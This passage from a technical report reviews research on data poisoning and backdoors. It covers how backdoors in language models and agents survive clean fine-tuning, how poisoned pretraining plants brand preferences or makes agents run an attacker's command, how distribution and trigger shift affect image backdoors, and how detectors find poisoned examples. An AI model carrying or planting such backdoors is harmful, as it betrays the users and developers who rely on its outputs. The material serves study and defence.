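The weight a on the core feature approaches its best value at a rate of 2, while the pattern's weight b shrinks at a rate of 0.0001, so the model can adapt to the new data 20,000 times faster than it loses the backdoor. If the second number is always zero in clean data, v is zero and b never changes.

Neural networks forget faster than this, because the same weights handle inputs with and without the trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean web text, attack success slowly declined. All the models started with almost perfect attack success, but the speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been arranged. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it, but this soon became rare. A developer who tests many odd phrases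 would then be less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

Training that directly corrects the planted behaviour works much better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their language-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut attack success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. A developer who does not know what a backdoor does could correct it only by chance, such as when ordinary safety training happens to cover it. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' harmful-compliance backdoor disappeared while the gibberish one survived, because safety training includes many harmful requests but developers have little reason to make it cover sudden gibberish.

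More recent experiments test agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), an ordinary backdoor planted through fine-tuning initially worked every time. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples lowered its success rate to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and 49% in one with 3 billion. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, did not remove the rest, and after 150 steps the success rates were 44% and 55%, respectively. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across many agents, later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, left others fully or partly in place, and redirected others.

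In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent with clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command. In the final agents, the backdoor's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% when the trigger was one that can occur in ordinary requests, and from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5% when it was a rare string. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

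A prompt counts as a success in these percentages if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A score of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate of 8% per attempt, and 10.5% with about 0.35%. The measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed once among many users, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it would be for a single request. Writing the poison in a second form lowered the 92.7% to 3.2%.

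### A planted preference

An attacker may want to influence what a model tells every user, without relying on a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tried this earlier, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how it works at different model sizes in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The poison consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one name over another, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus.

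For each pair of names, the researchers used 40 questions and answers as poison and kept 20 for testing. To test a model, they compared the probability it gave to an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models preferred the attacker's choice between 51% and 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, averaged over three pairs of names. The last two columns show the effect of instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations.

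| Parameters | Added at 0.001% | Added at 0.01% | Added at 0.1% | Added at 0.1%, after instruction tuning | Share of the effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

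Before instruction tuning, the highest poison rate shifted preferences by about 20 points at every model size. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of this shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining effects in the larger models are small enough to be partly noise, since there were only 20 test questions per pair of names.

The format of the poison mattered more after instruction tuning than before. Most of the results above come from poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text without speaker labels. The plain text shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the conversational version, but no positive effect remained after instruction tuning. Poison that looks more natural may therefore be harder to filter but also less likely to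 influence the finished assistant.

Graf and colleagues found that larger models retained less of the poison, while Hu and colleagues found that attack success increased with model size. These two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which trend would continue. One measured a mild preference on ordinary questions, and the other measured a specific action after a trigger. Graf and colleagues also gave larger models proportionally more pretraining data, whereas Hu and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for the attack that made models repeat their prompts. Souly and colleagues point to earlier work in which larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor through safety training, but the researchers in that work had planted the backdoor after pretraining.

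### Why count and rate can both matter

The number of poisoned documents needed may stay nearly constant because, as in the two-number example, the clean data contains almost no examples of a rare trigger to counteract the poison. If only the poisoned documents contain the trigger, gibberish follows it every time, however much other text there is, and the model needs only enough examples to learn the association.

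A general belief is different, because ordinary text also contains evidence about it. If 250 poisoned statements favour Citroën and 250 clean ones favour Renault, the poison makes up half of the evidence. In a training set 20 times as large, with 5,000 clean statements, the same 250 poisoned statements make up less than 5%. The poison rate would then matter more than the count. The same should apply to the overall quality of a model's text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* reports that damage to quality grows roughly as a power law in the poison rate.

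This is an interpretation, and Graf and colleagues' results fit it only partly. Their models trained on different amounts of data, so some trained on similar amounts of poison at very different rates. At a rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preferences shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000, and its preferences shifted by 11.1 points. The smaller model's preferences shifted by only 3.0 points at that rate. The amount of poison therefore predicts the shift better than the rate does in this comparison, even though the target is a belief. One reason could be that the larger model learns more from each example. Another could be that the web contains few direct comparisons of the two names, so the poison had little competition here as well.

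Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every request for these lists included the name "Michael". The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for requests with other names or none, a model fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael, but not to questions with other names. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

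Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, which a small example constructed for this report can illustrate. In it, the predicted strength of the German habit is 3a + b for a number task that mentions Michael, where the task contributes 3a and the name contributes b. Regularisation keeps a² + b² as small as possible. If every training example has both features and a target of 1, the solution is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The name alone then contributes only 0.1, so a question that mentions Michael but is about another subject gets an English answer. Adding clean number tasks without the name, which have a target of 0, forces a to 0 and b to 1, so the whole prediction now comes from the name.

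The effect extends beyond number lists. A small image classifier trained on 500 digits with a white patch and the wrong label "7" gave that answer for 9.8% of patched test digits from other classes. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. In the German experiment, with the size of the training set fixed, attack success peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and was zero when all or none were. The attacks in these experiments also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples to work.

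These results suggest that the amount of poison shouldn't be compared with the total amount of clean data, because different kinds of clean data have different effects. Clean examples that pair the trigger with a normal response should counteract the poison. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger can help a model single out the trigger, and unrelated text may have little effect either way. Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs always included plenty of ordinary text without the trigger, which may partly explain why a few hundred poisoned documents were enough.

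An experiment could test this by fixing the model size and total number of tokens while separately varying the numbers of poisoned examples, clean examples that contain the trigger, and clean examples that resemble the poison but lack the trigger. If the interpretation is right, adding ordinary text that contains the trigger should raise the number of poisoned examples needed. To test planted beliefs, researchers could invent two brands and control how many clean documents compare them. With no such documents, the planted preference should depend mostly on the number of poisoned examples. As clean comparisons become more common, it should depend increasingly on the ratio of poisoned to clean comparisons. If unrelated text weakened both attacks as much as related text did, the interpretation would be wrong.

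### Larger models and more complicated behaviours

No experiment described here has repeated the 250-document test on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. The closest is *Gaperon* (2025), a set of open French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. After pretraining on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, the triggers worked in about 90% of tests on the smallest model and 99% on the largest, so trillions of clean tokens did not remove the backdoors. But the developers used 25,600 poisoned examples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as 250, so the result doesn't show how few would be enough. *Apertus* (2025) describes another large open training run that included a very small amount of harmless poison, so researchers can study whether it survives realistic post-training.

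More complicated behaviours seem to need more poison. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned agents 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. No agent learned a backdoor that added an unwanted action to its normal work from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Even 750 were not enough when they made up 49% of the data, which is further evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents also misbehaved without the trigger, so the clean examples had a role similar to the one in Clarke and colleagues' work.

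Hu and colleagues' agents needed far more poisoned documents. With the rare-string trigger in their largest model, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts at a poison rate of 0.1%, but on only 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the slight rise at the lowest rate is probably noise. Even that rate corresponds to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish. Because the training set stayed the same size, these runs cannot show whether the count or the rate caused the decline.

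Neither quantity explains why some backdoors fail. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several planted behaviours in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked well in most models but succeeded in only 2% to 15% of tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Another, which changed the sentiment of a model's answers, worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one of similar size.

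The largest commercial models are much bigger than those in these pretraining experiments. Their training also often includes a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well poison would survive it. Most of the tests also reuse the training trigger in fairly similar text. Hu and colleagues did test file paths that were absent from the poison, and these worked almost as well as the original ones, but this change is narrow compared with the variety of inputs a deployed model receives.

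## Experiments in which deployment data or triggers differ from training

Most backdoor experiments use a single dataset. The attacker poisons some of its images, the victim trains a model on the poisoned and clean images, and the researchers test the model on held-out images from the same dataset with the same trigger. In practice, the attacker may only have images unlike the victim's, the model may receive new kinds of input, and the trigger may differ from the one used in training.

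Several studies vary either the data or the trigger. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) takes the poison from a different image collection. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) poisons classifiers built on features that a network learned from other data. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) restyles images and rewrites text to test a change in inputs. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) plants a backdoor in a model that a victim then uses to train another model on different images. *Lilith* changes the trigger. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) covers tables of records, which drift over time.

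| What differs | Study | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the poison and the victim's other data | Li and colleagues | Attack success falls as more of the poison comes from elsewhere |
| The data behind a pretrained network and the victim's labelled data | Lu and colleagues | A small amount of poison costs 0.9 to 21 points more accuracy |
| The fine-tuning data and the inputs in use | Liang and colleagues | Some triggers keep nearly all their success and others lose it |
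| The attacker's data and all of the victim's data | Wang and Zhao | Ordinary accuracy drops sharply but the backdoor persists |
| The trigger in training and the trigger in use | *Lilith* | At least 90% success with unseen triggers that match the original inside the network |
| The poisoned records and newer records used for retraining | Tajalli and colleagues | Success close to 100% in most tests on fixed datasets, the level from which a trigger could fade |

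### Poison from a different source

Li and colleagues consider a developer who collects data from several sources, only one of which the attacker controls. In their experiment, CIFAR-10 was the trusted source and ImageNet was the malicious one. They poisoned 1,000 training images, a poison rate of 2%, and tested the classifier on CIFAR-10 images. They then varied the share of poisoned images that came from CIFAR-10, and found that the attack succeeded less often as this share decreased.

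The experiments compared two triggers, a small patch of pixels and a second picture blended faintly over the whole image. Both worked about equally well when all the poison came from the same kind of data as the victim's. When the poison data didn't match the victim's, the patch worked clearly better.

Attacks also succeed less often when the poison comes from too few classes. In a test on aerial photographs with a poison rate of 5%, the patch trigger worked 91.6% of the time when the poison came from all classes, but 69.2% when it came from one. The blended-picture trigger's success rate fell from 79.8% to 32.9%.

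Li and colleagues attribute these losses to networks using the trigger together with the ordinary features of the poisoned images. An invented regression example shows how this could happen, with weight t on the trigger and weight s on whatever makes ImageNet pictures look different from CIFAR-10 ones. If every poisoned image has both the trigger and the ImageNet look, and a target of 1, then t + s must equal 1, and the smallest weights are 0.5 each. A CIFAR-10 picture with the trigger then scores only 0.5. If some of the poisoned images come from CIFAR-10, t alone must equal 1, so s falls to 0 and a CIFAR-10 picture with the trigger scores 1. Real data are noisier, so the change would be gradual.

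Correctly labelled ImageNet pictures without the trigger would also push s to 0 in this example. A developer who adds clean data from the attacker's source could therefore strengthen the backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues did when they added clean number lists. Varying the number of these clean pictures while holding the poison fixed would test this.

### Restyled images and rewritten text

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenFlamingo, a model that produces text about images, on pictures that an image generator had converted to an Expressionist or realist style. They poisoned 5% of the examples so that a trigger would make the model answer "banana". They then tested the model on ordinary photographs, which differed in style from both the clean and the poisoned training examples. The table shows attack success on photographs from COCO, a standard image collection.

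| Trigger | Fine-tuned on Expressionist images | Fine-tuned on realist images |
|---|---|---|
| Picture blended over the whole image | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Small patch | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Pattern optimised on the victim's model | 97.4% | 39.9% |

They summarise each result as a ratio. Judging by the reported values, this is success with the shift divided by success without it, capped at 1, although the printed formula has a sign reversed. The ratio for the small patch was 0.08 or 0.14, so the patch must have worked almost every time before the shift. A standard score for caption quality fell only from about 87 to 83, so the change of style did far more damage to this backdoor than to the model's ordinary ability.

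The patch became effective again when the researchers put some of the original pictures back. Its success rate stayed high as long as at least 10% of the fine-tuning data was in the original style, which was apparently enough for the backdoor to carry over to photographs. An attacker who poisons even a small amount of realistic data may therefore lose little if the rest differs from the deployment data.

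The regression example above cannot explain why the patch failed. The clean pictures also had the new style, so training should have put all the weight on the trigger. More likely, the network represents the same patch differently on a painting than on a photograph. This cannot happen in the example because the trigger is represented by its own number.

The two studies also differ on which trigger is more robust. The patch was more robust to mismatched poison in the CIFAR-10 classifier, while the blended picture was more robust to restyled data in OpenFlamingo. In BLIP-2, another vision-language model, the patch kept 94% of its success under one style and 1% under the other. A trigger's resistance to shift therefore depends on the model and the kind of shift as well as the trigger, and a developer cannot rule out a backdoor just because a similar one failed in another model.

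Changes to the text had milder effects. Triggers made of rare symbols still worked well when a language model had lengthened or shortened the questions in the fine-tuning data. A writing-style trigger was much more sensitive to this rewriting, as expected, since the rewriting alters the style.

Rewriting the answers generally made the attacks more successful. Liang and colleagues found that, for three triggers that gained from the rewriting, the match between the model's output and the image had weakened more on clean inputs than on triggered ones. They suggest that the trigger competes with the image's real content for influence over the answer, so anything that weakens the content helps the trigger. This is a correlation across a handful of attacks, but the same competition could explain how a backdoor keeps working after ordinary accuracy falls.

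### Why a trigger can outlast the core features

Core features often change when the data shift. For example, a new camera makes birds look different, and a new hospital has different patients. But a digital trigger can stay the same, because the attacker can add an identical pattern to every input.

In an invented two-class example, the core features give evidence of average strength c for the correct label, and the trigger gives evidence of strength t for the other label. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 is added to the total. The model is right on a clean input if c plus the noise is above zero, and the attack succeeds if t − c plus the noise is above zero.

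| Situation | c | t | Accuracy on clean inputs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 4 | 6 | 98% | 84% |
| Shift weakens the core features | 2 | 6 | 84% | 98% |
| Shift weakens both | 2 | 1 | 84% | 31% |

In the second row, the model becomes less accurate and the backdoor more reliable. The third row, which resembles the patch in OpenFlamingo, has the same clean accuracy as the second, so a developer can't tell from a drop in accuracy whether a backdoor still works.

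Wang and Zhao found a result like the one in the second row. They studied knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model partly to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Their attacker poisons the teacher's training and publishes the teacher. The victim downloads it and trains a student on clean data, so no trigger appears in the student's training set.

The attacker's teacher was trained on CIFAR-10. In the shifted test, the victim used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but combines CIFAR-10 images with downscaled ImageNet images. The teacher's accuracy was 64.58% on CINIC-10, compared with about 87% on CIFAR-10, and the students were also less accurate. The backdoor still succeeded 99.57% of the time in one student trained and tested on CINIC-10, compared with 98.53% in the corresponding student trained and tested on CIFAR-10.

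The one-point rise in attack success means little, because success was already near its maximum. The more informative result is that the backdoor did not weaken, which shows that a backdoor can survive a shift that lowers accuracy by more than 20 points. However, the test covers only one pair of datasets, and CINIC-10 contains some images of the kind the attacker used. A shift with no shared images would be a harder test.

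### Transfer learning

Many developers start from a feature extractor, a network already trained to turn an image into a list of useful numbers. They freeze it and train only a linear classifier on those numbers. Lu and colleagues kept the extractor clean and poisoned the labelled images used to train the classifier. Their attacks were indiscriminate and used no trigger.

The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 in both conditions. The extractor was trained on CIFAR-10 in the first condition and on ImageNet in the second, the transfer condition. Without poison, accuracy was 89.7% in the first condition and 93.0% in the transfer condition. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the attacker added 1,500 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones, a poison rate of 2.9%. Gradient cancelling looks for poisoned images that make training settle on a poor classifier chosen in advance.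 Feature matching has the same goal but first works out what the extractor should output for the poisoned images.

| Attack | Loss with the same data | Loss with transfer | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, images kept close to normal | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Gradient cancelling, no limits on the images | 29.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| Feature matching, tighter limit | 6.3 | 21.5 | 15.2 |
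| Feature matching, looser limit | 12.4 | 33.5 | 21.0 |

Lu and colleagues put the extra loss under transfer at roughly 2 to 10 points for attacks that optimise the images directly, and suggest that the distribution shift accounts for much of it. Across all their attacks at this poison rate, the extra loss ranged from 0.9 to 21 points.

The largest gaps are poor evidence that shift has an effect. Under transfer, 12% of the poison images that feature matching produced with the tighter limit had abnormally large pixel values, as did 18% with the looser limit. Removing these images cut the loss from 21.5 to 7.2 points with the tighter limit and from 33.5 to 6.7 points with the looser one. With the tighter limit, this almost eliminates the extra loss under transfer compared with using the same data. The unrestricted version of gradient cancelling has a similar problem. Its images were about 290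 times larger in magnitude than clean ones under transfer, but about 100 times larger with the same data.

The two conditions also used different extractors, a ResNet-18 with 512 output numbers and a ResNet-50 with 2,048, each trained by a different method. Gradient cancelling tries to reproduce a poor classifier that the researchers find before making any poison. This target classifier lost 43.6 points under transfer and 36.6 with the same data, so a difference of about 7 points existed before the attack. With as many poisoned images as clean ones, the unrestricted attack reached both targets, and its extra loss under transfer was 7.0 points. The difference between the extractors could account for all of that extra loss.

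A separate test altered every training image slightly. With a frozen extractor, accuracy fell by 7.6 points in one condition and 7.9 in the other, compared with about 75 points when networks trained from scratch faced the same kind of attack. At least for this attack, using a good frozen extractor reduced the classifier's vulnerability far more than transfer increased it.

### Triggers absent from training

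*Lilith*, from July 2026, calls a switch to triggers absent from the training data a trigger shift. It calculates the trigger generalization gap as

gap = max(0, success with the training trigger − average success with the new triggers).

The tests covered five image datasets and five network architectures. With 0.5% of examples poisoned, the new triggers succeeded at least 90.0% of the time on average in all 25 combinations. With 1% poisoned, average success ranged from 92.9% to 99.9%, and the gap was at most 3.5 points. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.4 points at the 0.5% rate.

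The victim model was not trained on these triggers. The attacker had chosen them so that a separate network represented them similarly to the original trigger. One test on CIFAR-10, at a poison rate of 1%, compared ways of choosing them.

| Triggers used after training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The training trigger | 99.5% |
| New triggers matched to it by a learned method | 97.1% |
| Random variations of the same general type, filtered for a match | 93.5% |
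| Random variations of the same general type, unfiltered | 75.0% |
| Triggers outside that type | 10.1% |

The last figure is the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The backdoor thus responded to a family of related patterns, not to just any unusual input.

The accompanying theory explains what "related" means. Suppose that, at the network's average internal representation of images with the training trigger, the attacker's label scores higher than every other label by a margin γ. Suppose also that moving the representation by a distance ρ changes each score by at most Lρ. The lead over another label can then shrink by at most 2Lρ, so the new trigger is certain to work if

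2Lρ < γ.

With γ = 6 and L = 1, any trigger whose images stay within a distance of 3 would succeed. How similar two triggers look to a person doesn't reliably show whether they meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so triggers beyond that distance may also work.

The distance between representations inside the network could also explain why a patch stops working on a new style of picture, since changing the background can move the representation as much as changing the trigger. The backdoors in *Lilith* still worked after ordinary image changes such as resizing, compression and added noise. This is some evidence that backdoors can survive accidental shifts, but these changes are much milder than turning photographs into paintings.

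### Drift and retraining

Records such as loan applications shift as prices, customers and forms change, and developers retrain their models on newer rows. Tajalli and colleagues planted backdoors in XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and in three neural networks, all trained on tabular data. Across five datasets, the backdoors had a success rate close to 100% in most cases. The attacker could read the whole training set and change labels, which is more access than an outsider normally has.

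Their method encodes each category as a number based on how common it is. If a category occurs c times and the most common one occurs m times, the number is (m − c)/(m − 1). With m = 1,000, a category that occurs 900 times becomes 0.10. If it occurs only 300 times in newer data and m stays the same, it becomes 0.70. A developer who recalculated this encoding before retraining would change the model's input for the same category. Ordinary drift can thus cause a trigger shift without any action by the attacker.

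Whether a trigger fades with retraining also depends on what happens to the poisoned rows. In the two-number example from the theory section, the weight on the planted pattern is about q/(2(q + v)), where q is the share of training examples that contain the pattern and v is the ordinary variance of the same input.

| Data used to retrain from scratch | q | v | Weight on the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
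| The original poisoned data | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.45 |
| Old data plus an equal amount of new clean data | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.42 |
| Old data plus nine times as much new clean data | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Data with the original poison rate but ten times the ordinary variance | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| New clean data only | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Doubling the dataset with clean rows hardly weakens the trigger, whereas dropping the old rows removes it immediately. Drift that makes the trigger's input more variable also weakens it, even when all the poisoned rows stay in the dataset. These results assume the developer retrains from random weights. If the developer continues training from the old weights, a backdoor can last much longer, as in the experiments on language models.

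Distillation gives some experimental evidence on retraining, because the student starts from scratch on clean data but still learns from the poisoned teacher. The student's training loss combines the correct labels with the teacher's outputs. Wang and Zhao's backdoor succeeded in the student 18.5% of the time when the teacher's outputs had a weight of 0.1 in this loss, 97.4% at a weight of 0.5, and 99.5% at 0.9. Clean data alone therefore did not make the student safe, and how much the student relied on the teacher mattered more.

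One method repairs the teacher before training the student. It fine-tunes a copy of the teacher on a small clean dataset, then adjusts the original to match the copy's internal responses. This cut the teacher's attack success rate from 99.97% to 5.8%, about the same as for a clean model, but also lowered its ordinary accuracy from 88.0% to 70.7%. A student trained from the repaired teacher regained most of the lost accuracy, reaching 85.7%, with an attack success rate of 3.3%.

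### Whether the harms add or multiply

To find out whether poisoning and shift make each other worse, researchers need four measurements. The error rates below are invented.

| Training data | No shift | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 15% |
| Poisoned | 6% | 30% |

Poison alone adds 1 point of error, and the shift alone adds 10. If the harms simply added up, the last cell would be 16%. If they multiplied, poison would raise the error by a factor of 1.2 and the shift by a factor of 3, giving 18%. The actual figure of 30% exceeds both, which is called an interaction. On the additive scale its size is

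30 − 15 − 6 + 5 = 14 points.

The clean model's error under shift is needed to tell whether the 30% came from the combination of poisoning and shift or from a severe shift alone.

The clearest interactions occur when the shift makes the planted pattern more common. In the two-number example at q = 0.001, neither the poison nor the shift does visible harm alone, but when half of the negatives carry the pattern, the two together cut accuracy on negatives from 84% to 69%. Adding or multiplying the separate effects would predict no harm. Yang and colleagues found a similar extra loss in image experiments.

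Lu and colleagues report all four cells for accuracy in transfer learning. With images kept close to normal, the error rates for gradient cancelling were:

| Training data for the classifier | Same data | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| Poisoned | 12.8% | 11.4% |

Adding the separate effects predicts 9.5% for the last cell, and multiplying them predicts 8.7%. The real figure is higher than both, so the effects interact by about 2 points on the additive scale. Transfer gave the more accurate classifier even with the poison. The researchers used the same random seed for every attack, so the results do not show how much the figures vary between training runs. The extractors also differed, which is a bigger obstacle to attributing the result to the shift. A fairer test would train the same architecture by the same method on two image collections, with the same limit on the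 poison.

Distribution shift can make backdoor attacks less or more successful. Mismatched poison and restyled images made some attacks much less successful, while rewritten answers made some more successful. In their main results, Li and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and *Lilith* do not report how often the trigger produces the attacker's answer in a clean model under the same shift. Wang and Zhao do not give a clean teacher's accuracy on CINIC-10, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 64.58% the backdoor caused.

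Testing a trigger on a clean model can show how much of its success comes from poisoning. Wang and Zhao took the trigger from an earlier distillation attack and tested it on a clean CIFAR-10 teacher. It produced the attacker's label 94.4% of the time, so its success hardly depended on a backdoor. Their own trigger produced that label only 4.9% of the time, so its success on CIFAR-10 does come from the poisoning.

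## Tests of methods that look for poisoned examples in a training set

A developer who does not know the trigger cannot test it on a clean model but does have the training set, so many defences search that set for poisoned examples and remove them before training the final model. Researchers judge these detectors by their true positive rate, the share of poisoned examples flagged, and their false positive rate, the share of clean examples flagged. Because clean examples are far more common, even a low false positive rate can mean discarding many of them. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a detector that flags 98% of the poisoned images and 2% of the clean ones removes 490 poisoned images and 990 clean ones.

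### Why every detector needs an assumption

A detector cannot tell backdoors from natural features without further assumptions. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show why in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet photographs and left the labels unchanged. Each altered photograph was a fairly plausible picture of a cat in a hat, but the trained network then leaned towards the answer "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. In another of their examples, which involves no poisoning, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

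Two identical datasets could both contain many cats in hats, in one case because the cats' owners liked hats and in the other because an attacker added them. A detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. More computing power would not help. The developer needs outside information, such as what clean data look like or how attackers behave.

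Every detector therefore relies on an assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data, but clean-label poisoned examples can help. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering, a detector explained below, on backdoors that had arisen in ordinary training. The detector's scores for sets of clean images overlapped with its scores for sets that also contained backdoored images, and it rated many of the clean sets as more suspicious.

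### Poison that separates from its class

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes that the poisoned examples in a class form a separate group in the network's internal features. If an attacker adds images of planes with a coloured pixel to the class "bird", the network has to use the pixel to classify them as birds, so its internal features for these images should differ from those for real birds.

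1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record a feature vector rᵢ for every image from a late layer of the network, and subtract the class average r̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred vectors vary most, known as the top singular direction.
4. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction, ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from every class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and train a new network.

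In an invented example with two features, the class "bird" contains five birds and one poisoned plane.

| Image | Features | After centring | Score | Score if the second feature varies three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 4 | 9 |
| Bird | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | 4 | 9 |
| Bird | (3, 3) | (0, 1) | 0 | 9 |
| Bird | (3, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 | 9 |
| Bird | (2, 2) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
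| Plane with pixel | (8, 2) | (5, 0) | 25 | 0 |

The class average is (3, 2). After centring, the squares of the first feature add up to 34, those of the second add up to 4, and the products of the two features add up to zero. The top direction is therefore (1, 0), and the plane has by far the highest score. If the second feature varied three times as much, its squares would add up to 36 and the top direction would be (0, 1). The plane would score zero, and the method would remove real birds.

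The poison rate matters for the same reason. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the distance between the average poisoned and average clean feature vectors, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The poison adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along the line between the two averages, and this has to stand out from the natural variation. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

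Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

This requires a distance of about 8 standard deviations when 10% of the class is poisoned, 24 at 1% and 77 at 0.1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller distances may be enough in practice.

Spectral scoring of raw inputs can miss a pattern that does a lot of damage. In the two-number example from the theory section, a pattern in one training example out of a thousand left the classifier close to guessing on negative examples that carried it. But among the positive examples, the first number has a variance of 1, while the second, which carries the pattern, has a variance of only about 0.002, so spectral scoring of the raw inputs would miss it. The method works only if the network amplifies the trigger. This fits the experiments, in which scoring raw images failed but scoring features from late layers worked.

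The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 clean images per class. Their triggers were small shapes or single pixels. In the main results, the method missed at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images. In the worst case with 250, it missed 57, but retraining still reduced attack success from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a clean network. Merging cats and dogs into a more varied class called "pets" did not defeat the method. However, the method removes images from every class, including classes with no poisoned images. If the developer expects up to 500 poisoned images, the method removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of these 7,500 images are clean.

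Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, make a similar assumption but divide each class into two groups. They record the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce them to about ten numbers per example, and apply k-means, which finds the two clusters with the least internal variation. Since k-means always produces two clusters, they test three ways to decide whether one of them is poison.

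- Relative size. With 15% of a class poisoned, the clusters usually held about 15% and 85% of it. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30% to 70%.
- The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly.
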